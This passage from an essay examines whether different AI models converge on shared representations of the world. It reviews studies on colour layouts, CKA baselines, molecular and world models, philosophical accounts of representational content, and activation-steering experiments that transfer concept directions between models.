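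The surviving candidates would be those already causally connected, such as dogs, photographs of dogs and descriptions of dogs. In Huh and colleagues' idealised one-to-one world, these would all fit equally well. In real data, the closest fit is likely to be with something causally close to the model, such as the text it learned from, because each step back towards the dogs adds differences.

A deeper difficulty with letting the best fit decide what a map represents is that no map could ever be wrong, provided that we counted enough imaginary districts as candidates. Suppose a map places Clayton a kilometre too far north. It would perfectly fit an imaginary district with Clayton in that position, so it would count as an accurate map of that district. Lewis would exclude the imaginary district as unnatural, but a real district elsewhere might happen to fit better than this one, and the map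 would still be a bad map of this one. We call Clayton's position on the map a mistake because someone surveyed this district to make the map, and because travellers use it here. For a network, the corresponding facts would have to come from the history of its data or from how it uses its states.

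## Tests of where the shared structure comes from

Vision models and language models both learn from data that people produced. Someone chose to photograph a scene, and someone, perhaps the same person, wrote about it. Those choices could themselves make the picture and the text match, so agreement between the two models is evidence about the scene only to the extent that the choices don't explain it.

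Detectives have the same difficulty with witnesses. Suppose a witness is three times as likely to report a green getaway car if the car was green as if it was not. That report triples the odds that the car was green. A second, equally reliable witness who independently reports the same colour triples the odds again, for a combined factor of nine. If the second witness is only repeating the first, the factor stays at three. Witnesses who have never met can also fail to be independent, since both may get the colour wrong if they saw the car under the same yellow street lamp.

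Laboratories often train vision and language models separately, but the data for both reflect what people can sense and choose to record. Ramidi and Scharp point out that recordings closely follow human needs. Ordinary photographs capture light with wavelengths from about 380 to 780 nanometres, the range that human eyes detect, and people usually take them from about eye level. Compression software discards detail that people tend not to notice, and engineers choose sound-recording rates to suit human ears. A species that flew overhead or lived deep underwater would collect very different pictures.

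People also choose what to record. Ramidi and Scharp describe two people looking at the same dog. One photographs it and the other describes it. The photograph shows fur and the description mentions it because the dog has fur. But there may also have been a drain beside the dog that neither person recorded. Part of the match between pictures and text therefore comes from what people find worth their attention, and most pictures and text on the internet reflect such choices.

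Models may agree because they share a human way of selecting and dividing up the world, or because they share an architecture. Even in the first case, the agreement would have some value as evidence, because people's attention responds to dogs and a camera responds to light. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one source of agreement at a time and checking whether the agreement changes.

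### Colour from words and from pixels

Colour is a good test case because text and pixels carry information about it in very different ways. The neighbouring pixels of a photograph are not arranged to match the way people write about colours.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues did the text half of the comparison in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the positions of the matching samples in the CIELAB (or LAB) colour space. They then took vectors for the same names from the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and compared the similarities between the vectors with the similarities between the colour positions.

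The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of comparisons that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best layers scored between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on the model and on how the researchers presented the names. A score of 0.33 means that a model and CIELAB agree about which of two pairs of colours is more alike about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. Simple counts of the words that appear near each colour name scored between 0.11 and 0.17, so some of the layout can be recovered from word counts alone. An older kind of word vector scored 0.23.

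Warm colours fitted CIELAB better than cool ones, which Abdou and colleagues connect with evidence that people communicate warm colours more efficiently. Colour names that often occur in fixed combinations fitted worse, presumably because a phrase like "red tape" reveals little about the colour red. The layout in the text thus reflects how people use colour words as well as how the colours look.

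Huh and colleagues repeated the text comparison with 20 colour names and added one for images. They sampled pixels from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and counted how often each pair of colours occurred within four pixels of each other. From these counts they calculated pointwise mutual information, as in their idealised world, and placed the colours in three dimensions so that strongly associated colours were close together. After rotation and rescaling, the layouts from pixels and from two language models all looked roughly like CIELAB. The paper shows this only with side-by-side pictures, so it is hard to judge how close the match is.

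The pixel result has an ordinary explanation. Most surfaces are much the same colour all over, and shading changes gradually, so neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Almost any collection of photographs would therefore give a rough ordering of colours. Lens blur and compression add some smoothness, but most of it comes from real surfaces and light. Yet a table of neighbouring pixels recovers the layout even though it has no states that could plausibly stand for red.

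### Which property the colour layout tracks

CIELAB is modelled on human perception, so it does not measure reflectance, the share of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. The human eye has three kinds of colour receptor and reduces the light it receives to three numbers, so two surfaces with different reflectances can look identical under the same light.

A simpler eye, with one receptor that adds up the light from two wavelength bands, shows how this happens. One surface reflects 80% of the first band and 20% of the second, while another reflects 50% of each. The receptor's total is 1.0 for both surfaces, so the distance between them is 0 in a colour space designed for this eye, but the distance between their reflectances is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42.

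An ordinary camera also records three numbers per pixel, in channels that suit human vision, so much of the difference between such surfaces is lost before a vision model receives the photograph. The people who wrote the text couldn't see the difference either. Pixels and colour words are otherwise unusually independent, but both have lost much the same information, so neither study could have found that models track reflectance in full.

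The layout could still be about how alike colours look to people, how people talk about them, or which groups of reflectances look alike to people. Philosophers who think that colours are physical properties of surfaces often identify them with groups of this last kind, so the match with CIELAB is compatible with their view. It doesn't favour their view over its rivals, though, because the groups get their similarity structure from human vision. A kernel that fits one of these candidates will therefore fit the others about equally well.

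### Changing the meaning or the appearance

If the representations of vision and language models match because both encode what a scene contains, removing an object should reduce the match more than changing the scene's colours does. He, Trott and Khosla (2025) tested this in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, using 1,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes. They fitted a linear map to predict one model's vectors from the other's, then measured how well the predictions correlated with the real vectors for pictures not used to fit the map. This method gives separate scores for predicting vision from language and language from vision, which a comparison of kernels does not.

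The main tests used eight pairs of models, with BLOOM and OpenLLaMA on the language side. He and colleagues later repeated them with three other families of language model:

| Change | BLOOM and OpenLLaMA | Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM |
|---|---|---|
| Picture in shades of grey | No drop | Small drop |
| Picture rotated by 15 degrees | No drop | No drop |
| Objects kept, background erased | Drop | Drop |
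| Background kept, objects erased | Larger drop | Drop |
| Only the caption's nouns kept | Drop from vision to language only | Drop in both directions |
| Caption's words scrambled | Largest caption drop, from vision to language only | Drop in both directions |

He and colleagues conclude that the shared code is "truly semantic". Their results are evidence against the match depending mostly on colour, but otherwise they separate meaning from appearance less cleanly than they seem to. Erasing the background of a photograph changes its appearance far more than rotating it slightly does, and a fairer comparison would erase just as many pixels without removing any object. DINOv2, the vision model in these tests, was also trained to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. Those alterations usually include colour changes, so training encouraged the model to ignore them.

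Scrambling the captions raises a similar problem. A scrambled caption keeps every word, yet in the main tests it did more damage than a caption reduced to its nouns. Word order carries meaning, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" describe different scenes, but a language model may also process jumbled text badly. The small drop for grey pictures in the newer families may occur because captions mention colours, as He and colleagues suggest. In a picture of a red bus, the colour would then be part of the meaning as well as the appearance.

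He and colleagues also averaged the vectors of several captions for the same picture. Agreement rose with the number of captions, up to about ten, but averaging did not help when they paired captions with the wrong pictures. They take the average to be closer to a core of meaning that doesn't depend on the medium. They may be right, but averaging also keeps what people tend to mention and drops what only one writer noticed, so it strengthens the influence of human selection as well as that of the scene.

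The world claim and the statistics claim both predict the main result. Erasing a dog from a photograph removes both the animal that the vision model might represent and the pixel patterns that go with captions about dogs.

### What untrained networks share

Architecture is easier to isolate, because researchers can compare networks before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* did this with 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. Versions of the models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. The untrained models also shared more of their five nearest neighbours, 59% against 44%.

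Untrained networks agree well because, even without training, a network processes its input in a fairly orderly way, so two problems that share many words will probably get similar vectors. When two such networks process the same problems, the vectors in each reflect some of the similarity already in the text. The paper concludes that training makes models diverge from a common starting point.

However, the scores don't show that the remaining agreement is just left over from shared architecture and data. Two people who have never played chess may sort photographs of chess positions in much the same way, by how many pieces are on the board. After years of study they may agree less overall, but their agreement would now come from what they know about chess. Similarly, trained models could have replaced the similarities in their input with learned ones that match less closely across models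 but better reflect what the input is about. Comparing each trained kernel with its untrained version would help to settle whether they did. The trained average also varies a good deal within the paper, which reports scores of 0.83 to 0.90 when it groups the problems by difficulty.

The baseline most weakens claims about models that receive the same inputs. It is a weaker objection to claims about convergence between vision and language models, because two untrained networks inherit much less common structure from pixels and tokens. The blind-matching experiments found some agreement between language models and an untrained vision network, but much less than with a trained one.

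A further result in the paper is harder to reconcile with the idea that models have similar representations because they represent the world accurately. Representations were more similar on hard problems, with an average CKA of 0.897 on those that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because there are fewer ways to solve a mathematics problem correctly. Pairs of models that gave different answers also had more similar representations than pairs that gave the same answer.

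### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models avoid some of the problems with internet data, because data about molecules doesn't depend on people's choices about how to frame an attractive picture. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms. Others read SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of characters. The collection also includes protein models and three general language models.

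Edamadaka and colleagues report that models that read strings agreed with models that use atomic positions, and that the highest score between these two types exceeded the highest between vision and language models. Agreement between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures was nearly twice as strong as between the string and atomic models. Materials models that predicted energies more accurately were also more similar to the best model. Edamadaka and colleagues take these results to suggest that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

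The sources are still not fully independent. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that the small molecules in their test were close to their most stable shapes, so a string listing which atoms are bonded carries most of the relevant information in the atomic positions. The materials models learn energies that come from calculations, and two groups of models learned from different versions of the calculation, so the researchers had to correct for the difference before comparing the groups' errors. A state in such a model might represent a material's energy or the energy that a particular method assigns to it. This is the distality problem again, even though the property of interest is unusually well defined.

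Training data mattered more than design. Models of different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than models of the same design trained on different datasets. The statistics claim predicts this rather well.

The pattern changed when Edamadaka and colleagues tested materials models on large molecules unlike anything in their training. The models' representations matched less closely on which molecules were nearest neighbours, but became more similar overall. Almost all the models performed poorly, and they grouped by architecture instead of by training data. They seem to have defaulted to similar representations that leave out much of what matters about the molecules. If so, their overall similarity is not evidence that they represent the molecules accurately.

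A model can also be accurate without resembling other accurate models. MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations had little in common with those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it found a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and it does perform worse than one of the well-aligned models on a broader test. Without such a test, anyone could dismiss an accurate but unusual model as one that had failed to generalise.

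### Models that predict a simulated world

In AI research, a world model is a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment, usually after a given action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained several world models on five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze and handling a rope. Every model used the same predictor design, but each received its input from a different vision network with fixed weights. The researchers measured how many nearest neighbours each predictor shared with a reference predictor.

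Predictors that received input from transformers, the design behind most recent language and vision models, generally grew more like the reference during training, but the one that used ResNet, an older design, did not. Li and colleagues also checked whether the predictors were similar only because their vision networks were. After one pass through the training data, the predictors mostly agreed with each other less than the vision networks did. By the tenth pass their agreement had often recovered, although the predictors had not generally become more like their own inputs. This is fairly good evidence that learning to predict the same environment produced some of the agreement.

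The predictors shared their design, environment and training examples, and only the vision network varied, so their similarity is not evidence of agreement between independent sources. Agreement also did not closely follow ability. The ResNet model succeeded in 76% of its maze trials, slightly more than the 72% to 74% for models built on the three larger versions of DINOv2, yet it shared the fewest neighbours with the reference. A network can apparently handle the maze about as well while organising its states differently.

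Li and colleagues also joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another, with a small trained adapter between them. In the maze, the joined models succeeded 72% to 90% of the time. In a harder task, they succeeded 0% to 64% of the time, and the two worst combinations used the same model for the first half. Some pairs of predictors therefore have states that can replace one another, at least after an adapter translates them.

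### What text leaves out

If text fully recorded sensory and bodily experience, language models should be able to judge how strongly people associate a word such as "lemon" with taste, touch or movement. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a study of how these associations change with a word's context, cites work by Xu and colleagues suggesting that language models may struggle with such judgments for words in isolation. It describes this as consistent with the idea that a lack of sensory and bodily experience limits what the models can represent. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) discuss research by Xu and colleagues as a way to distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses and movements.

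The gap may not be permanent, and it may not come from missing information. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* also cites a study in which further training on some human ratings substantially improved the models' judgments. The extra training may have added information that ordinary text lacks, or it may have taught the models to use information they already had. Better scores alone don't show which. As evidence on the other side, He and colleagues cite research in which language models predicted human sensory judgments and recovered the spiral arrangement of musical pitch, where notes an octave apart lie close together.

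Missing sensory detail is weak evidence about what a state stands for. Someone born without a sense of smell can still think about roses. Missing detail matters more for judging whether models agree independently. Models can't agree on information that pictures or touch would provide but text lacks, so the structure they share will tend to concern what people both perceive and write about.

### Five theses and a dragon

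Claims about convergence often slide from "models agree" to "models are right" and then to something grander. Ramidi and Scharp separate five theses about the structure that models share:

| Thesis | What it says about the shared structure | Their position |
|---|---|---|
| Representational alignment | It exists | Accept |
| Convergent alignment | It is growing | Neutral |
| Alignment accuracy | It represents the world accurately | Neutral |
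| Increasing accuracy | Its accuracy is increasing | Neutral |
| Platonic representation | It represents the fundamental structure of reality | Reject |

The other four theses depend on the first. The Platonic thesis also depends on the accuracy thesis, but not on the growth thesis. Ramidi and Scharp say that Huh and colleagues defend all five without clearly distinguishing them.

The list is useful, but it omits a step that matters for content. A map can be accurate or inaccurate only if it is a map of somewhere. The accuracy thesis therefore presupposes that the shared structure has content, and none of the five explains what would give it that content or make the content determinate.

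Their best-known argument against the Platonic thesis concerns dragons. The English word "dragon" has a vector close to those for "serpent" and "monster", and the Portuguese word has a vector close to those for "serpente" and "monstro". They say pictures of dragons are also near pictures of serpents and monsters. The structure is the same in each case, even though there are no dragons for it to represent.

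They also appeal to secondary qualities, which, unlike shape, depend on the perceiver. In John Locke's example, someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both into water at room temperature. The water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one, so the felt warmth can't simply be a property of the water. Colour is another traditional example, and the match between models and CIELAB fits the argument well, since models can share a structure that depends as much on human observers as on the surfaces they observe.

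A third argument comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue". In Ramidi and Scharp's version, something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald anyone has observed is both green and grue. "Grue" looks artificial because its definition contains an "or", but someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need an "or" to define "green". Ramidi and Scharp conclude that our ordinary categories might be equally gerrymandered in terms of whatever is fundamental. The example is arguably more relevant to determinacy, because all the emeralds in today's training data fit both words, so two models could agree perfectly about them whether their shared state meant *green* or *grue*.

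### Whether the arguments reach Huh and colleagues

Together, these arguments make a strong case against the claim that shared structure always represents something fundamental. It is less clear that Huh and colleagues make that claim. Their stated hypothesis concerns a statistical model of how probable different combinations of events are. They mention the fundamental laws of nature as a reason to expect the model to be simple, which does not imply that the model represents those laws. A statistical model of the weather can be excellent without including atoms. The arguments about secondary qualities and fundamental categories therefore mostly apply to a stronger thesis than the stated one, although Huh and colleagues invite the stronger interpretation when they talk of an "ideal reality" outside a cave.

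The dragon is more troublesome because Huh and colleagues assume that every picture or sentence is an observation of an event. Ramidi and Scharp object that plenty of writing doesn't record observations of the world. Huh and colleagues could reply that drawing the dragon was itself an event, which their loose definition allows. But if the relevant events include acts of drawing and writing, the shared structure around "dragon" is a regularity in what people produce, just as it is on the statistics reading.

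Dragons can also serve as a control. If representations of dragons are as similar across models as representations of lizards, the similarity for lizards can't by itself show that any state tracks lizards. Ramidi and Scharp use dragons as an illustration, but researchers could run the test by comparing representations of equally common words for real and imaginary animals. A defender of the world reading might say that artists assembled dragons from snakes, bats and lizards, so the structure comes indirectly from real animals. This is plausible for dragons' wings and scales, but less so for their habit of hoarding gold.

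The example shows that a state like "dragon" can't get its content from reliably detecting the thing it represents, as the simplest causal theories require. It doesn't show that the state lacks content. The word "dragon" is meaningful even though dragons don't exist, and anyone who thinks a dragon lives in the local quarry is mistaken.

Ramidi and Scharp do not conclude that the vectors are meaningless. They propose that words and images get their meaning from the whole process that produces them, in which people perceive, act on and represent things. Patterns in human experience then cause matching patterns in text and pictures. On this account, a language model's words can be about dogs if dogs were involved in the process "in the right way". They present this as a sketch, and it depends mostly on the quoted phrase. The process also involved photographs of dogs and horses mistaken for dogs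 in poor light, so the account needs a way to exclude them.

### Data that could separate the two readings

One useful test would use data that isn't filtered through human perception. Suppose researchers trained one model on images from a camera with dozens of colour channels, and another on chemical analyses of paint. If both models grouped paints by pigment, and separated paints that look identical to people, human colour vision could not explain the agreement. Ramidi and Scharp suggest comparisons across cultures and species for similar reasons. But even structure that doesn't depend on how people see could be only a regularity in the data.

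Their other proposal is to use a simulated world whose hidden factors the researchers control, which comes closer to distinguishing the two readings. Li and colleagues' tasks run in simulators of this kind, but their study measured neighbours and planning success and did not test which properties of the simulation the shared states track.

A direct test might use weight in a simulated world where large objects are nearly always heavy. One model learns from silent videos of objects colliding, and the other from written reports of how far each object sank into mud. Neither source states any object's weight. After training, the researchers introduce large hollow objects and small lead ones. If the models' shared state varies with size, they have probably learned only the easiest regularity in their data. If it varies with weight in both models, that favors the world claim over the statistics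 claim.

A defender of the statistics reading could answer that weight is just a regularity in how objects collide and sink. To respond, the researchers would need a case in which the state misrepresents the weight. They could hide a magnet under the mud, so that a light iron ball sinks as if it were heavy and the "heavy" state becomes active. The state might then stand for weight and be wrong, or it might stand for a tendency to sink and be correct. If further evidence about the ball led the network to revise its estimate and predict the ball's next collision differently, that would be a reason to treat the first response as a mistake. But this test depends on how the network uses the state, which comparing kernels cannot show.

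## Interventions that test whether shared structure is used

The Survey of India produced maps for the colonial government on which the distances between dots matched the distances between towns. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to India's settlements, mountains and rivers, given a suitable way of pairing pebbles with places, so the match alone was not much of an achievement. The maps were an achievement because people can easily see how far apart two dots are and the government cared how far apart the towns were.

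Shea's account of content includes both points. A structural correspondence is exploitable if the system's processing responds systematically to the relation between its internal states and the matching relation in the world matters for the system's tasks. It fixes content only if it also explains how the system performs those tasks. A task here is an outcome that the system reaches reliably from different starting points and that has the right history. For example, natural selection may have favoured the outcome, or the system may have learned from feedback to produce it.

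The main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region that contains place cells. Each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular spot, and the cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another. According to several models of how rats plan, the rat can activate these cells in sequence without moving and use the links between them to find the shortest route to food. This works because the links match the distances between places. On Shea's account, two cells that activate each other therefore represent two places as close together.

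A honeybee dances to show others the direction of nectar, and similar dances indicate similar directions. But a bee that watches one dance doesn't compare it with others before flying off, so its behaviour doesn't depend on how the dances are related. Each dance has content because it carries information about the nectar, and the similarity structure of the whole set plays no part in fixing that content. The same could be true of a kernel, since it lists similarities between states that the model itself may never compare.

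Shea also requires the explanation to be "unmediated". Suppose someone hangs a lamp above each spot in the rat's maze. The place cells now also match the layout of the lamps, but only because the lamps match the layout of the places. The match with the places explains the rat's success, so the cells don't represent lamps.

The rat's movements tie each place cell to a place, so the links between cells do not have to fix content by themselves. Shea thinks the need for these ties to agree with the links is an important source of determinate content. A new cell with no such tie could still stand for a place through its links to other cells, but those cells would already stand for places. A text-only language model has no comparable ties to places or colours, because its inputs are always words.

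### Two tests for language models

Williams applies this account to language models using two separate tests. One is causal sensitivity, which requires that the model's later processing respond to the internal relation. For example, if neurons differed slightly in colour and their shades happened to match some pattern in a person's surroundings, the shades would represent nothing, because the brain doesn't respond to them.

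The test of success relevance is whether the model's success depends on how well the internal relation matches the outside domain. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain could, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses those distances, their match with the asteroids doesn't help the frog catch flies.

Researchers have sometimes overlooked causal sensitivity. Williams and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to detect from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and presented this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state that carries information is a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark therefore later changed the relevant activations to see whether the model's outputs changed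 accordingly.

Success relevance is harder to establish for a model that has only processed text. Williams considers the finding that language models arrange colour names somewhat as people see the colours. The model may be exploiting a match with how writers use colour words, such as which words tend to appear near "turquoise" or "navy". Those patterns of use resemble the layout of real colours, so the model's states would resemble it too, as a side effect. The real colours would then be like the lamps in the maze. Names that are common in fixed phrases, such as "red tape", fit the layout less well, which is some evidence for this explanation.

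### If Poland's capital moved

Whether a correspondence contributes to success depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and nobody retrains the model. The model still answers "Warsaw" when asked for Poland's capital. This is an error if its task is to name capitals, but if its task is to predict the next word of human text, the answer is as good as before, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

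Once the news spreads and people start writing "Kraków", the old answer is wrong by both standards. The standards give different results only after the world has changed and before the text has, so it is hard to tell them apart by testing a model's accuracy on ordinary questions.

Williams follows Shea in using the system's history to choose between candidate contents. On this approach, a frog that snaps at a small dark pellet has failed, since the habit persisted because it helped frogs catch food. For a language model, the relevant history is its training.

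During pre-training, a model receives part of a text and assigns probabilities to possible next words. The training procedure then adjusts the model according to the word that came next, so training favours the most likely continuation even when it is false. Williams concludes that the task of a model with only this training is to produce probable text.

Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. The raters may be told to prefer honest and helpful answers, so training now discourages some false answers because they are false. On Williams's view, such a model can acquire the task of answering truthfully, and "Warsaw" would then be an error.

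Williams seems right about pre-training. The fact that Warsaw is Poland's capital arguably helped to shape the model too, since it is why people write "Warsaw", but where the text contradicts the fact, pre-training fits the model to the text.

The case for human feedback is weaker, because much the same reasoning applies to the raters. A rater who hasn't heard about the move will prefer "Warsaw", and the network that imitates the raters will too. If the standard is whatever training would have rewarded, it looks more like approval than truth:

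| Standard for the answer "Warsaw" | Before the news spreads | After the news spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts what people write | Success | Failure |
| Pleases raters who rely on common knowledge | Success | Failure |
| Names the capital | Failure | Failure |

This objection might prove too much, because children also learn capitals partly from teachers who can be wrong, and we don't conclude that a child's task is merely to please the teacher. If raters looked up each answer, their approval would depend more closely on the facts. So the strength of Williams's argument depends on how the raters worked, which we can't tell from the label "human feedback".

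A further difficulty is that raters see only a small share of the facts a model can state. The model probably answered "Warsaw" before any feedback, and later training may have left that answer unchanged. Williams assigns tasks to the system as a whole, so a general task of answering truthfully could still cover questions about Poland. But it is less clear that feedback gave the particular states involved in this answer a new function.

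The task also doesn't determine what the model's internal states are about. Williams notes that even a model trained only to predict the next word might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. To continue a story narrated by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the true capital and then shift towards a likely mistake. After the move, such a model's state for Poland's capital could be false even when its prediction is correct. Another model could give identical answers by going straight from "Poland" to "Warsaw" because of how the words occur together.

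### Why alignment scores cannot show use

Landau and Keren hold that alignment scores can't solve the disjunction problem because any account of what fixes content has to separate correct representation from error, and the scores don't indicate which activations are mistakes.

Suppose two vision models have identical kernels, and both group a dimly lit horse with dogs. One opens a kennel door for dogs, and the other counts four-legged animals crossing a road. The first makes a mistake when it lets the horse into the kennel, but the second is right to count it. If content depends on use, the state the models share may stand for *dog* in one and *four-legged animal* in the other, and even a perfect alignment score would not reveal the difference.

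Landau and Keren therefore call on researchers to identify which states carry content, trace their causal role, and explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task. They emphasise the later parts of a system that use a state, and recommend mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's components produce its behaviour. These requirements are similar to Williams's two tests.

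Landau and Keren's argument is weaker when they cite Gröger and colleagues as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. Gröger and colleagues study the similarity scores that two networks can reach by chance, and how width and depth inflate them. Their proofs concern the baseline for comparing networks, not what any activation represents. Landau and Keren, however, say the paper proves that larger models allow more spurious correlations between activations and "target properties", which makes it unclear which activations contribute to content.

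Chance agreement and the disjunction problem are different problems. Two models may share a state that reliably responds to both dogs and dimly lit horses, and their agreement would survive any correction for chance. Conversely, if all the measured agreement between two models were due to chance, each might still have a state with determinate content. Landau and Keren also describe the agreement that survives the correction as "task-relevant", whereas Gröger and colleagues conclude only that models share local neighbourhoods. The main argument about alignment scores seems sound without this support.

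### Turning countries into capitals

Researchers can test causal sensitivity by changing a model's internal state and observing what it does next. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, did this with GPT2-Medium, a small and now very old language model. Each layer adds to a running vector, and researchers can work out which word the vector would produce if processing stopped there. When the model was asked for Poland's capital, that word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" at the end of layer 19. A vector added by layer 19's feed-forward network caused the change.

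Merullo and colleagues copied this vector into a different setting, a repeating string of nonsense such as "table mug free China". They used it to replace the output of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23. Nothing in the string indicated that the next word should be a capital city, but the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

Made-up coordinates show how one vector could work for many countries. Suppose Poland is at (1, 0) and Warsaw is at (1, 2), so adding (0, 2) leads from Poland to Warsaw. If China is at (4, 0) and Beijing is at (4, 2), the same step works. But if Armenia is at (7, 0), Yerevan at (9, 1) and Vienna at (7, 2), the step leads from Armenia to Vienna, an error that Merullo and colleagues actually observed. The step succeeds only where a country and its capital are related in the same way as Poland and Warsaw, so the intervention tests a relation between representations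 as well as the representations themselves.

They also extracted vectors for capitalising words and for putting verbs into the past tense. The results were mixed:

| Relation | Intended word became the top prediction | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital city | 21.3% | About 37% |
| Word to capitalised word | 53.5% | About 4% |
| Present tense to past tense | 7.8% | About 19% |

In many other cases the intended word rose in the ranking without reaching the top. The correct capital city's average rank, weighted toward high places, rose from about tenth to third. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the 37% of cases without effect involve countries that the model had not linked strongly to their capitals, perhaps because text seldom mentions them. This is plausible, and the share without effect was only about 20% for American states, but they did not test it directly. Differences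 in how the model splits names into tokens also caused some errors.

An intervention can make a model do something that it wouldn't normally do, so evidence about ordinary processing also matters. Merullo and colleagues removed feed-forward networks from several models and found that the models became much worse at recalling answers that weren't in the prompt, while performance fell far less when the prompt contained the answer. In the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, for instance, removing 24 of these networks cut accuracy on one task by 73% when the model had to change a word's capitalisation, but by only 17% when it could copy the word. The networks therefore seem to do this kind of work even when researchers don't intervene.

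Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, not for relations in which several items can share an answer. Their interventions also worked less well in a larger model, GPT-J, except for capitalisation.

Williams uses the study by Merullo and colleagues to illustrate causal sensitivity, but also speculates that when a prompt gives France and Paris as an example, the model might compute the difference between their vectors and apply it to Poland. If so, the model would be directly using the relation between two of its own states. Merullo and colleagues showed that a fixed vector can turn many countries into their capitals, but not that the model calculates this vector by comparing France with Paris.

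In the capitalisation result, the same kind of vector addition turns "brown" into "Brown", which is a relation between two written words. The use of vector addition for Poland therefore doesn't show that the relation is between a country and a city rather than between their names. Confirming that the failures involve rarely mentioned countries wouldn't settle this, because a model would do worse on those countries whether it relied on word patterns or had learned about the countries themselves from text.

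### An elephant direction from a text model

Merullo and colleagues moved vectors between contexts in the same model. Murphy and Brostow tested whether directions that control one model can also control another, which bears more directly on convergence. They studied 45 language, vision and multimodal models and used a method called the Jacobian lens to find the direction that most promotes each word or image category.

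The calculation begins with the word's output vector, u, which the model uses to score the word at the end of processing. The Jacobian, J, is a table that records how much each number in the final layer changes after a slight change to each number in the earlier layer, averaged over many inputs. The direction is then

v = Jᵀu

Suppose the first number in the final layer equals twice the first number in the earlier layer plus its second number. If a word's score is that final-layer number, then u is (1, 0) and v is (2, 1). Changing the earlier layer's first number therefore affects the word's score twice as much as changing its second number by the same amount.

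Among 23 language models, the CKA between directions from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. The output vectors alone gave 0.64, and shuffling the words reduced the late-layer figure to 0.002. When Murphy and Brostow gave the layers random weights but kept the trained output vectors, the CKA was 0.57. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the output vectors, but training the layers adds a good deal. The models' ordinary activations had a similar CKA of 0.76.

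They then fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and used it to carry the directions for 300 other words from the first model into the second. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburettor", so they compared the side effects of each transferred direction with those of the second model's own direction for the same word. The correlation in late layers was 0.72, compared with 0.78 for a free linear map, which can also stretch and shear the space. The rotated directions made the intended word the top prediction in more than 95% of cases.

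In the best-known example, Murphy and Brostow took the "elephant" direction from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and subtracted its "dog" direction. They rotated the result, using a rotation fitted on words that did not include the test objects, and added it to the visual states of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Qwen then reported an elephant when given a photograph of a dog. Over 24 pairs of objects and four source models, three of them text-only, Qwen named the new object in 87% of tests, compared with 99% when they used its own directions. When they altered only one half of a picture containing two similar objects, Qwen named the new object for that half alone in 92% of tests.

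Murphy and Brostow tested whether the intervention merely forced a word into the answer by asking questions that didn't name the object, such as whether it was alive or had wheels. Where the old and new objects called for different answers, the altered model gave the answer that fit the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% before the change. Just writing the new word in the prompt produced that answer 17% to 21% of the time. This suggests that the added direction affected more than the final choice of word. But the model also named the new object in 26% of tests on plain grey images, so some of the effect is probably a bias towards producing the word.

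Statistical patterns in text can explain a fair part of the result. When the researchers replaced Llama's directions with vectors from GloVe, an older method based on counts of which words occur together, the Qwen model named the new object in 51% of tests. GloVe's vectors have only 300 dimensions, and the rotation between Llama and Qwen reached 74% when limited to a similar number. The remaining 23-point gap could come from patterns in text that simple counts miss.

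The Qwen model had also learned from pictures paired with text, which may have created the link that the rotation uses. Murphy and Brostow therefore tested 19 image classifiers that had never processed text and that sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. Directions transferred both ways in all 437 pairings with a language model, but with only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. The shared structure is again fairly coarse. About two-thirds of the effect was shared with closely related categories, as if a push towards one breed of dog mostly raised the scores of dogs in general. The intended category's score rose more than those of all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

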